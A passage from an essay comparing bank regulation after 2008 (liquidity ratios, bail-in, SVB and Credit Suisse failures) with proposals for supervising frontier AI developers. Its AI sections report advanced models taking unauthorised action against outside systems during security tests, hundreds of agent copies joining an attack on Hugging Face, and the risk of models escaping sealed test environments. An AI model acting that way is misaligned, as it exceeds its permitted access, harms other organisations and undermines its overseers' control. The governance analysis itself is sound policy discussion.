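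Regulators need to know which banks' failures would spread, but not what might cause those failures. The score they use to measure a bank's systemic importance is relative, like Mehta's autonomy scale for AI models. If every bank in the sample doubled in size and complexity, no bank's score would change, though the system would be more dangerous. American regulators partly avoid this problem with a second score that uses fixed reference amounts.

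### Enough cash for thirty days

The main liquidity rule is the liquidity coverage ratio:

*easily sold assets ÷ net cash expected to leave in 30 days of stress ≥ 100%.*

The invented bank with £20 of government bonds owes £94. Suppose it owes the money to these lenders:

| Lender | Amount | Share assumed to leave | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with insured deposits | £70 | 5% | £3.50 |
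| Companies with uninsured deposits | £20 | 40% | £8.00 |
| Other banks, with loans due this month | £4 | 100% | £4.00 |
| Total | £94 | | £15.50 |

Ignoring any money due to come in, the bank's ratio is 20 ÷ 15.5, or 129%, so it passes. But if the companies withdraw everything, the outflow is £27.50 and the bank has to sell loans in a hurry. The rule works whatever starts the run, as long as regulators have guessed correctly how fast each kind of lender will withdraw. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, requires banks to fund long-term lending with money that is likely to stay for at least a year.

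### Debt that turns into equity

Some of the perpetual bonds that count as Tier 1 capital convert into shares, or lose their value, when a bank's CET1 ratio falls below a set level. Suppose the invented bank owes £2 on bonds that convert into shares when its ratio falls below 7%. If the bank loses £3 on mortgages, its equity falls to £3 and its CET1 ratio to 6.2%. The bonds then convert, which reduces the bank's debt by £2 and raises its ratio to 10.3% without anyone having to raise new money in a panic.

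Regulators apply the same idea to a much larger amount of debt at the largest banks, which must have capital and long-term debt worth at least 18% of risk-weighted assets. This lets the authorities make investors pay for a rescue, a step known as bail-in. In the approach American regulators prefer, a parent company issues the bonds and owns the banks that serve customers. If the group fails, only the parent enters insolvency proceedings, so its bondholders take the losses and the subsidiaries stay open.

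A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how a bank would be wound down if it failed. It lists the services that must continue, the staff, computer systems and contracts they depend on, and the parts of the bank that could be sold. Writing the plan can reveal that a bank has no workable way to wind down. In April 2016 American regulators told five of the country's eight most systemically important banks that their plans were not credible and had to be revised.

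A resolution plan doesn't depend on predicting why the bank will fail. But someone has to decide that it has failed, usually over a weekend, and the bank still needs cash on Monday. Converting bonds into shares brings in no money to pay depositors, so even a bank with enough capital for a rescue may need temporary loans, according to *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı*, a report on emergency funding in the Turkish newspaper Dünya.

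### Deposit insurance and the lender of last resort

Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in the United States, and £120,000 in Britain since December 2025. Its main benefit is preventing panicked withdrawals. But insured savers also stop caring whether their bank is reckless, which is one reason governments that insure deposits also regulate banks.

A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to a solvent bank that can't raise cash elsewhere. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot argued that in a panic a central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good collateral.

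This would let the invented bank survive the run that made it fail in the reverse stress test. Withdrawals of £44 would wipe out its equity because, after selling its bonds, it would have to sell mortgages cheaply to raise the last £24. If the central bank will lend three-quarters of the value of good mortgages, the bank can pledge £32 of them, borrow the £24 and sell none. Its equity stays at £6, less the interest on the loan.

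A central bank doesn't need to forecast a panic to make emergency loans, since it lends after the panic has started. But it has to judge within hours whether a bank is solvent, while the value of that bank's assets is in doubt. The borrowing bank also has to do the paperwork for its collateral beforehand.

### The scramble for cash in March 2020

As the pandemic spread, investors tried to turn nearly everything into cash at once. Frightened investors usually buy US government bonds, which pushes yields down. This time funds and foreign governments sold them, and the yield on ten-year bonds rose from about 0.5% on 9 March to about 1.2% on 18 March. Hedge funds that had bought bonds with borrowed money sold too. Money market funds, which savers treat much like bank accounts, suffered a run.

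The Federal Reserve did much more than lend to banks. In a month it increased its holdings of government bonds by more than $1 trillion, and it also lent dollars to foreign central banks and supported money market funds. It offered to buy up to $750 billion of company bonds. The market began to recover before the Fed had bought any, and it ended up buying only about $14 billion. A credible promise of support can calm investors with little actual spending, just as deposit insurance can keep depositors from rushing to withdraw their money.

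Banks came through well. Companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars on their credit lines, and the banks paid. That is some evidence that the post-2008 capital and liquidity rules worked. But one rule, the leverage ratio, may have made the bond market worse. It counts a government bond like any other asset, so banks needed more capital to buy the bonds that investors were selling. The Federal Reserve temporarily exempted government bonds from the ratio in April. Economists disagree about how much the ratio had mattered, since banks would have limited their purchases in that market anyway.

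### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served American technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021, to $189 billion, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The borrowers would repay, but the bonds lost value as interest rates rose. A £100 bond that pays £1.50 a year for ten years is worth only about £76 once new bonds pay 4.5%. By the end of 2022 SVB had lost about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so it still reported a CET1 ratio of 12% and equity of about $16 billion.

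On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to start-ups whose investors knew one another. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, together more than four-fifths of the deposits SVB held at the end of 2022. Regulators closed the bank that day. SVB had not prepared enough collateral to borrow what it needed from the Federal Reserve in time.

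After Congress relaxed the post-2008 law in 2018, the Federal Reserve eased its requirements for banks of SVB's size. SVB therefore didn't have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, and its first supervisory stress test wasn't due until 2024. It would probably have passed that test, because the scenarios then in use assumed falling interest rates. The liquidity rule might have helped. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by Barr, estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of easily sold assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. But even if SVB had met the rule, it could not have paid out $142 billion in two days.

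Supervisors had already identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Better forecasting would not have helped much, because supervisors did not force the bank to fix the problems they had found.

SVB was not on the list of systemically important banks, yet within two days the government decided that its failure threatened the system. It guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve offered banks loans for up to a year against government-backed bonds, which it accepted at face value, so a bank could borrow £100 against the £76 bond. These terms were more generous than Bagehot recommended, and they gave other banks reason to think that regulators might cover losses from the same mistake.

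### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, was on the list. At the end of 2022 it had a CET1 ratio of 14.1% and a liquidity coverage ratio of 144%, well above what regulators required. But it had lost CHF 7.3 billion that year after a series of scandals and bad investments, and clients had withdrawn about CHF 110 billion in three months. On 15 March 2023, days after SVB failed, its largest shareholder ruled out giving it more capital, and the run resumed.

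The Swiss central bank offered Credit Suisse CHF 50 billion, but this did not stop the run. On 19 March the government arranged for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion. According to *डूबते बैंकों को बचाने की व्यवस्था कैसी*, a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, the central bank provided CHF 168 billion in emergency loans. The government also agreed to cover as much as CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses above a certain level.

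Credit Suisse's capital ratio compared what the bank owned with what it owed on a given day, but its customers were judging whether the business had a future. A bank that will lose money for years can be solvent now and still be a bad place to keep deposits. Credit Suisse also had bonds that were supposed to absorb losses if the capital ratio fell too low, but it never did. The Swiss regulator therefore used a clause about extraordinary government support to write off CHF 16 billion of these bonds, while shareholders, who normally lose first, still got CHF 3 billion. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, partly because the bank had been adequately capitalised, and the regulator appealed.

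Credit Suisse also had a resolution plan, but the authorities chose not to use it. They feared that imposing losses on a global bank's investors days after SVB's failure would spread the panic. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, later concluded that the plan could have worked, though it found obstacles, such as American securities law, that are still unresolved. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB 2025 Resolution Report* (2026) says that the basic legal frameworks are now mostly in place, and that the FSB's remaining work includes carrying out bail-ins across borders and funding banks during resolution.

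Each rescue merger also makes the next one harder. Clancy (2025), in *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals*, reported that the largest banks could already be too big to take on a failing rival's assets.

### Buffers and public support

In 2023 public money stopped the runs, and capital helped determine who paid for the losses afterwards. UBS bought Credit Suisse for far less than the stated value of its remaining equity, which gave UBS room to absorb losses. UBS repaid the central bank and ended the government's guarantee in August 2023 without having used it. SVB's hidden losses left it with much less equity, and its failure caused the American deposit insurance fund an estimated loss of about $20 billion, which the fund recovered from other banks. The effects of public support and capital can't be separated as clearly for March 2020, because public support prevented most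 of the losses that would have tested the banks' capital, even where authorities also released buffers.

The buffers therefore seem to do more to make rescues cheap than to prevent them. They may also have prevented some rescues that nobody knows about, since a bank can absorb a loss without it being reported.

If rescues remain likely, governments should arrange the money beforehand, and most have not. The FSB spent 2026 reviewing how 19 jurisdictions would provide temporary funding to a large bank in resolution when private sources had run out. Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding* says that fewer than half had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use. Amar Ujala lists the ratings:

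| Rating | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Britain, Hong Kong, Japan, United States |
| Largely compliant | Canada, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea |
| Materially non-compliant | Australia, Brazil, China, EU, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Non-compliant | Argentina, India |

Switzerland received a low rating even though it had just been through a rescue. Its permanent scheme was still before parliament. The EU's problem is the size of its fund, according to the Swedish outlet Realtid's *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*. The euro area's fund for failing banks had about €81 billion and no prepared route to more public money. A planned credit line of up to €68 billion needs every euro country's approval, and Italy has never ratified it. Realtid points out that the bank Nordea has assets worth nearly nine times the fund. That comparison overstates the gap,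 because a failing bank needs to replace only the funding it loses, not its whole balance sheet. Still, Credit Suisse borrowed about twice what the fund contains.

The FSB rated the funding arrangements, not the strength of the banks, and Argentina's central bank disputes its rating, arguing that its banks are unusually well capitalised. But a backstop is better planned in advance than improvised, and planning one requires only an estimate of how much cash could leave a bank.

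### Are the new rules really macroprudential?

In Kress and Zhang's view, most of the rules written since 2008 still protect firms one at a time. They sort the reforms into three groups:

| How macroprudential | Reforms |
|---|---|
| Mainly firm by firm | Stress tests, liquidity requirements, regulation of large firms outside banking |
| Almost system-wide | Systemic surcharges, the countercyclical buffer, mortgage rules |
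| System-wide | Limits on exposure to one counterparty, central clearing |

Under the liquidity rules, a bank that hoards cash in a panic to keep its ratio above 100% makes itself safer, but it may do so by refusing to lend to others who need the money. The standard American stress test has a similar limitation because it leaves out contagion.

The system-wide rules act on the links between firms. In the United States, a large bank's exposure to a single counterparty can't exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, so if all the invented bank's £6 of equity is Tier 1, it can risk at most £1.50 on any one firm. In central clearing, a clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and takes collateral from both. If one side fails, the clearing house pays the other. AIG's credit default swaps were not centrally cleared in 2008. However, clearing houses have themselves become too important to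 be allowed to fail.

Kress and Zhang use the pandemic, SVB and Archegos as examples of what the firm-by-firm approach misses. Archegos was an investment firm that borrowed from several banks to make the same large bets on a few shares. Each bank saw only its own loans. When the bets failed in March 2021, the banks rushed to sell the shares and together lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

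They would merge regulators or, failing that, make better use of existing powers through capital and liquidity requirements that change with conditions, stress tests that include contagion, and closer attention to shared exposures. They accept that the reforms improved financial stability. I think their categories are useful but a little too strict, because a firm-level buffer also protects everyone the firm owes money to, and after 2008 nobody could treat a large bank's failure as a private matter. Their stronger point is that an authority can't see a shared exposure if it looks only at separate firms.

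The Bank of England has tried to examine the links between firms directly. In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which reported in November 2024, about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, said what they would do in a sudden market shock lasting ten days. The Bank worked out how their combined responses would affect prices and the supply of loans, then asked the firms again. Some funds had planned to borrow more than their banks would have lent. In the scenario, sales also overwhelmed the market for sterling company bonds. The government bond market held up better, partly because funds had become more resilient after pension funds' forced sales in 2022 led the Bank to buy £19 billion of bonds.

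Somebody still chose the shock, but the exercise showed how firms would react to one another, so nobody had to guess their reactions. It had no pass mark and set no requirements, so nobody was forced to fix the problems it found.

### Shared weaknesses in AI testing

In 2026 several AI developers had the same kind of accident within months of one another. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute. The pauses that followed applied to individual developers, although four organisations with separate staff and safety rules had failed in a similar way.

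This might be a coincidence, if their models became capable enough at about the same time. It might also reflect a shared cause, such as similar training methods, the same software for isolating models, or the same idea of what a realistic test looks like. We can't tell which from the public accounts. The difference matters because a shared cause would remain if each developer fixed only the fault it had found, and the next developer to reach the same level of ability would presumably repeat the accident.

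Testing contractors could also be a common exposure. Suppose three developers hire the same firm to build their test environments, and the firm makes a mistake in sealing them off from the internet. That one error could let all three companies' models out in the same week. Each developer could miss this risk because it sees only its own supplier, which has a good record, but a supervisor with all three contracts could spot it. No supervisor currently collects a list of these contracts. Compiling one would take little work and would not require anyone to predict the error.

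Testing an AI model can cause the harm the test is meant to detect, because testing a model's hacking skills means running a system with those skills. A bank stress test is a calculation, and usually the worst result is that bad news gets published. Requiring more AI tests without safer places to run them would therefore increase the danger.

Running many copies of one model is also a common exposure in itself. METR, which investigated OpenAI's July incident, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Independent banks sometimes panic together, and copies of the same model have much more in common than banks.

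### The Financial Stability Board's letter

On 31 August 2026 the FSB released a letter that Andrew Bailey, who chairs it, had written to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20. The FSB (2026) summarised it as a warning about frontier AI and said the most immediate danger was AI's effect on cyberattacks. Bailey asked governments to make supporting the safe release of new models a priority, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack.

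According to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*, he wrote that many countries have no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models. He also argued that differences between countries are themselves dangerous, because firms everywhere share technology suppliers and an incident in a badly prepared country can spread. He said firms should prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch.

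Most of this advice is about resilience, and firms can follow it without predicting which model will cause trouble. The advice on model release, however, requires somebody to judge a model before its release. It is also outside the FSB's reach, because the FSB coordinates financial authorities and most finance ministries don't supervise AI laboratories. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October the FSB sent the G20 a final set of sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, which its members do supervise, and said that safe adoption would remain on its agenda for 2027.

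### AI companies as critical suppliers to finance

EU financial regulators can already oversee some technology companies directly. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector, based on how much damage its failure would do, how many important firms depend on it, and how easily those firms could replace it. These criteria resemble those used to score banks for systemic importance. In 2025 regulators designated 19 firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

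CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that officials at a Paris event on 2 December 2026 expected AI companies to join the list. No specialist AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on it yet. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected them to join "sooner rather than later". Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security fixes, though tight deadlines could lead to the rushed, faulty fixes that worry the Bank of England.

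Designation would give supervisors information about AI companies that they can't easily get now, such as which banks use which model for which services, and whether ten banks all plan to switch to the same substitute. It would not prevent failures. Google Cloud was already on the Dora list when it had an outage in October that affected several European financial firms for hours, and Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. The overseers can inspect a supplier, make recommendations and fine it for refusing to cooperate, but the strongest sanction falls on its customers, whom national authorities can order to stop using it. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control regulators will have over the cloud companies, since the list covers only some EU subsidiaries.

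Under DORA, regulators also assess a company only by the financial firms that buy from it. A developer would not qualify if banks had never used its model, even if criminals could use that model against them.

### Systemically important AI developers

Mehta proposes a broader designation, the Systemically Important AI Institution, for laboratories whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the AI industry. He would base it on their models' abilities, their share of computing power and how many other systems depend on them. Designated laboratories would face heavier requirements in proportion to their overall footprint, even if no single model stood out. Smaller and open-source projects would avoid most of these requirements.

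He gives no formula, and Basel's five-part score would be a reasonable place to start. The harder problem is that a small laboratory with hardly any customers might train a model that could do great harm. A list based on size can miss the firm that causes the next emergency, as happened with SVB, so a designation for AI would need a second criterion, such as a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. His triggers for individual models would partly fill that gap.

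Designation may not last, either. After 2008 the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can designate large firms outside banking for stricter supervision. It designated four (AIG, GE Capital, MetLife and Prudential), and none still had the status by the end of 2018. Mehta notes that the council tightened its rules in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of that.

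In his scheme, four expert groups would receive incident reports and do something like the work of a resolution authority. They would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. The groups would be independent of the laboratory that reported, and could isolate a model, cut off access and warn others. The most serious cases would go to the US National Security Council. He also hopes the groups would notice when a trick that works on one laboratory's agent is likely to work on others, which a laboratory reviewing its own models can't see.

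### Shutdown and retirement plans

A living will for an AI developer would have to cover at least two cases. The developer might need to withdraw a dangerous model while staying in business, or it might fail while its models are still in use.

Withdrawing a model requires a list of the services that depend on it and a way to warn their operators. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers get some practice from routinely retiring old models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025 with hardly any notice, users complained so strongly that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Those users mostly missed a familiar chatbot. An operator that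 had built hospital or payment systems around a model would have a stronger complaint, but a developer can't restore an unsafe model just because customers want it.

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. If the company that owns the weights goes through an ordinary bankruptcy, the person in charge has to raise as much money as possible for creditors, which could mean selling the weights to the highest bidder. The security staff who protect the file may also leave because they might not be paid. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but the promise doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards.

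A resolution plan could settle this beforehand. It could name the people who would guard the weights, set aside enough money to pay them and keep essential services running for some months, and limit any sale to buyers who meet a security standard. An outside trustee could hold the money to keep it from creditors. Regulators would have to estimate the length and cost of a wind-down, but they would not need to know why the company failed. As Credit Suisse showed, they would also need to be willing to use the plan.

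## Keeping protections in place in quiet years

A bank's owners pay for its buffers every year, but nobody sees the benefit until a crisis arrives. If a country has a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year, its chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. A minister who relaxes the rules will therefore probably leave office before anyone can tell whether it was a mistake, while banks and borrowers notice the savings at once. Several institutions help bank regulators resist this temptation, though they have only slowed the loosening of the rules. AI governance has hardly any such institutions.

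### Who defends the bank rules

The Basel Committee has no legal power to impose its standards. Central bankers founded it at the end of 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its members, who now come from 28 jurisdictions, negotiate standards, promise to write them into national law, and publicly rate one another's laws. In 2014 they rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

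Most members adopt most of the standards anyway, partly because common rules weaken the complaint that strict regulation sends business to foreign competitors. The reciprocity rule for the countercyclical buffer weakens the same complaint. Suppose Britain sets its buffer rate at 2% and France sets its at zero. If each bank followed only its home country's rate, a French bank could lend £100 to a British company with £2 less capital than a British bank would need, and could charge less. British banks would lobby against the buffer, and French banks would continue the risky lending. Under Basel III, French regulators must apply the British rate, up to 2.5%, to French banks' lending in Britain, so Britain can raise its buffer without putting its own banks at a disadvantage there.

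Laws also limit politicians' influence over regulators. Governors of the Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years, longer than any president, and the Fed pays its costs from its own income, so Congress can't withhold its funding. But the Fed has less independence in regulating banks than in setting interest rates. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important regulations to the White House for review. The order exempted the Fed's interest rate decisions but not its supervision of banks. That month Barr stepped down as head of supervision to avoid a dispute over whether Trump could remove him, though he remained a governor. In Britain, a 2023 law gave bank regulators a secondary objective of helping the economy to grow and compete.

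Another safeguard is to have supervisors follow one bank all year, even when nobody expects trouble. In 2014 the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups. The teams read daily and weekly reports, met managers and asked them how they had become comfortable with a decision. Some American supervisors have desks inside the banks, while British ones mostly work from their own offices.

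### How the rules loosen

In May 2018, after years without a banking crisis, Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying tougher rules to banks from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Supporters said the old threshold burdened banks that posed no danger to the system. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had made this argument to the Senate in 2015, when his bank had about $40 billion of assets. The bank had more than $200 billion by the end of 2022 and failed the following March. According to the Fed's review, supervisors had also become slower to act because they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them.

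The failure briefly pushed policy back toward stricter rules. In July 2023 American regulators proposed to complete Basel III with rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan, even on television, and in September 2024 Barr offered a version that would have raised requirements by about 9% for the biggest banks. Regulators adopted neither version, and in March 2026 they proposed another that would slightly lower requirements.

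They also loosened the leverage ratio for the eight largest groups. The old rule required capital equal to 5% of total exposure. The new one, finalised in November 2025, requires 3% plus half the bank's systemic surcharge, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs 4%. Regulators estimated that capital requirements would fall by only about $13 billion for the parent companies, which must still meet risk-weighted requirements, but by more than $200 billion for the subsidiaries that take deposits.

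The regulators said they eased the leverage ratio because it had become many banks' main constraint instead of a backstop, which discouraged them from trading government bonds when markets most needed buyers. Barr replied that banks would probably use the freedom to pay shareholders or seek higher returns. He also warned that less capital in the subsidiaries would make their failure more likely and more costly for the deposit insurance fund.

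The Bank of England cut its capital benchmark in December 2025, citing lower average risk weights, better measurement of risk and the reduced systemic importance of some banks. The first reason is open to doubt, since lower risk weights may only reflect more optimistic models. Britain also postponed its last Basel III rules to January 2027 while it waited to see what the United States would do, and the EU delayed its new rules for trading businesses for the same reason. The argument for such caution, given in INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, is that strict European rules have arguably made banks there less profitable than their American rivals. If every country accepts this argument, the least strict large country sets the standard for the others.

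Some loosening may be justified, including for government bonds, given what happened in March 2020. The danger is a series of cuts that each look reasonable, with nobody responsible for assessing their combined effect. Supervision can shrink in the same way. In October 2025 the Fed announced it would cut its supervision division's staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

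Anthropic's safety framework, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause the development of more powerful models if the company didn't have adequate safeguards, but the company removed the promise in February 2026. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a proposal for an industry regulator, reports Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

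Anthropic's new policy makes its safety precautions depend on its lead over competitors, whereas a bank's capital requirement doesn't fall when a rival is catching up. If Anthropic built a model that it couldn't yet control well, it might pause with a six-month lead but continue with a two-week lead, though the model would be equally dangerous in both cases.

Still, Anthropic's reason is serious. A developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, and a promise that a company expects to break misleads everyone who relies on it. Anthropic delayed pretraining for six weeks later in the year, so it has not given up restraint, but nobody outside the company can require it to hold back.

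Bank regulators solved a similar problem with reciprocity. A government could copy this approach by requiring the same safeguards for every model that people in its territory use, wherever the developer trained it. That would protect careful developers from being undercut at home, but it wouldn't cover models that foreign developers use only internally.

### Supervisors inside the laboratories

Legal scholar Peter Wills argues for copying bank supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Under his proposal, supervisors could demand almost any information from a developer and choose what to examine. This would make the system harder to game, because a company can't prepare for questions it doesn't know in advance. Supervisors could also delay a model's release, order changes to it or withdraw it.

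Supporters of this approach argue that supervision should be continuous, because a model may do serious harm inside the company before it is released. Supervisors would read regular reports, receive automatic data from the developer's monitoring systems, and sometimes investigate one subject in depth, for instance by repeating a safety test that gave a surprising result. This is expensive, and only banking and nuclear power have full supervision of this kind. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a country could afford a supervisory team for each.

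Supervisors can keep protections in place without predicting which model will go wrong, but they have to recognise a problem when they see one. Bank supervisors can use agreed measures of risk, while AI supervisors would often have to judge evidence that experts interpret differently.

Hughes would create a new agency to employ the supervisors, who would be present from the early stages of a model's design. He wants Congress to start with model safety alone. He thinks politicians failed to regulate social media because they tried to tackle everything from privacy to teenagers' mental health. He concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes identified dangers without acting on them, and that some administrations have tried to reduce supervision to a checklist.

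Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered something similar in September 2026. Hughes writes that Amodei promised outside experts entry passes, computers and almost full access, so they could watch the company's systems at work as well as test models before release. Amodei also asked governments to make the arrangement official, citing bank supervision as a precedent. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the offer.

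Embedded evaluators could start work without waiting for Congress, and they might notice things that a test before release would miss. But they would be there by the company's permission, so they could only persuade it to fix a problem, whereas a bank supervisor can force a bank to do so. The company could also narrow their access later, just as it dropped its pledge to pause, and would be most likely to do so when competition was intense or the evaluators had found something embarrassing.

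### An industry body under a public agency

*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a regulator funded by developers and overseen by a government agency. It would be based on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The regulator could require every developer to let experts attack its models before release. Because this rule would apply to all developers, it would address Anthropic's objection to acting alone.

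Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Laboratory staff would help write the audit rules, and industry money would let the body pay market wages, which governments often can't. The proposal accepts that the industry might capture its regulator, but argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying and a formal process would at least make that influence public.

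FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm has much influence over it. An AI body might have six, all of which would gain from a weak rule on testing. Its independence would depend on whether outside directors had a majority and whether the public agency could impose a rule that the board had rejected. The proposal leaves many such details open.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

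- monitoring of models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Large banks had most of these layers before 2008. They are worth having, but they work only as well as the standard people check against, and here each company can choose its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They also set no minimum level of protection, so an outsider couldn't tell if a company weakened its protections in a quiet year.

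The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, also says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". Until then, a company can leave without breaking any rule.

### The Frontier Act

The most developed American bill is the Frontier Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the sponsors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, and each tier has the duties of those below it as well as its own:

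| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
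| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

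The reports, audits and verifiers would operate in quiet years and require little foresight. The emergency order requires much more foresight, because somebody must show that a foreseeable disaster is close. The bill defines such a disaster as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a weapon, a model's own crimes or its escape from control, so a danger that arose in some other way would not count.

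Verifiers would accept a developer's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and this standard could also weaken protection over time. In quiet years the benefits are visible and growing, while the risk is an estimate that critics can call exaggerated. The 4.5% capital minimum for banks doesn't depend on repeating this comparison each year.

Another provision would let officials raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds without a new law, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. That would make it easier to exempt developers than to add them. The 2018 rollback in banking also worked by raising a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give a reason to want a power to lower the thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training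 almost certainly used too little computing to cross the 10²⁶ line. They would base coverage on a company's total spending, as bank regulators do with size, and then look at all its activities. The bill uses both computing and spending, so it would not cover a rich developer that never trained a model above the computing line.

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The main dispute is over state regulation. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,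 2026) says she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Stricter state laws can keep protections in place when Congress loosens federal law, as long as federal law only sets a minimum. If it replaces state laws, one vote in Congress can later weaken the rules everywhere. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called one bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to comments published by Capitol Releases. States face pressure too. A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His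 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

### Rival proposals for stopping a model

Two rival proposals give the power to stop a model to someone else:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | The Secretary of Commerce | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | When a similar disaster is foreseeable and imminent |
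| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After certain serious incidents |

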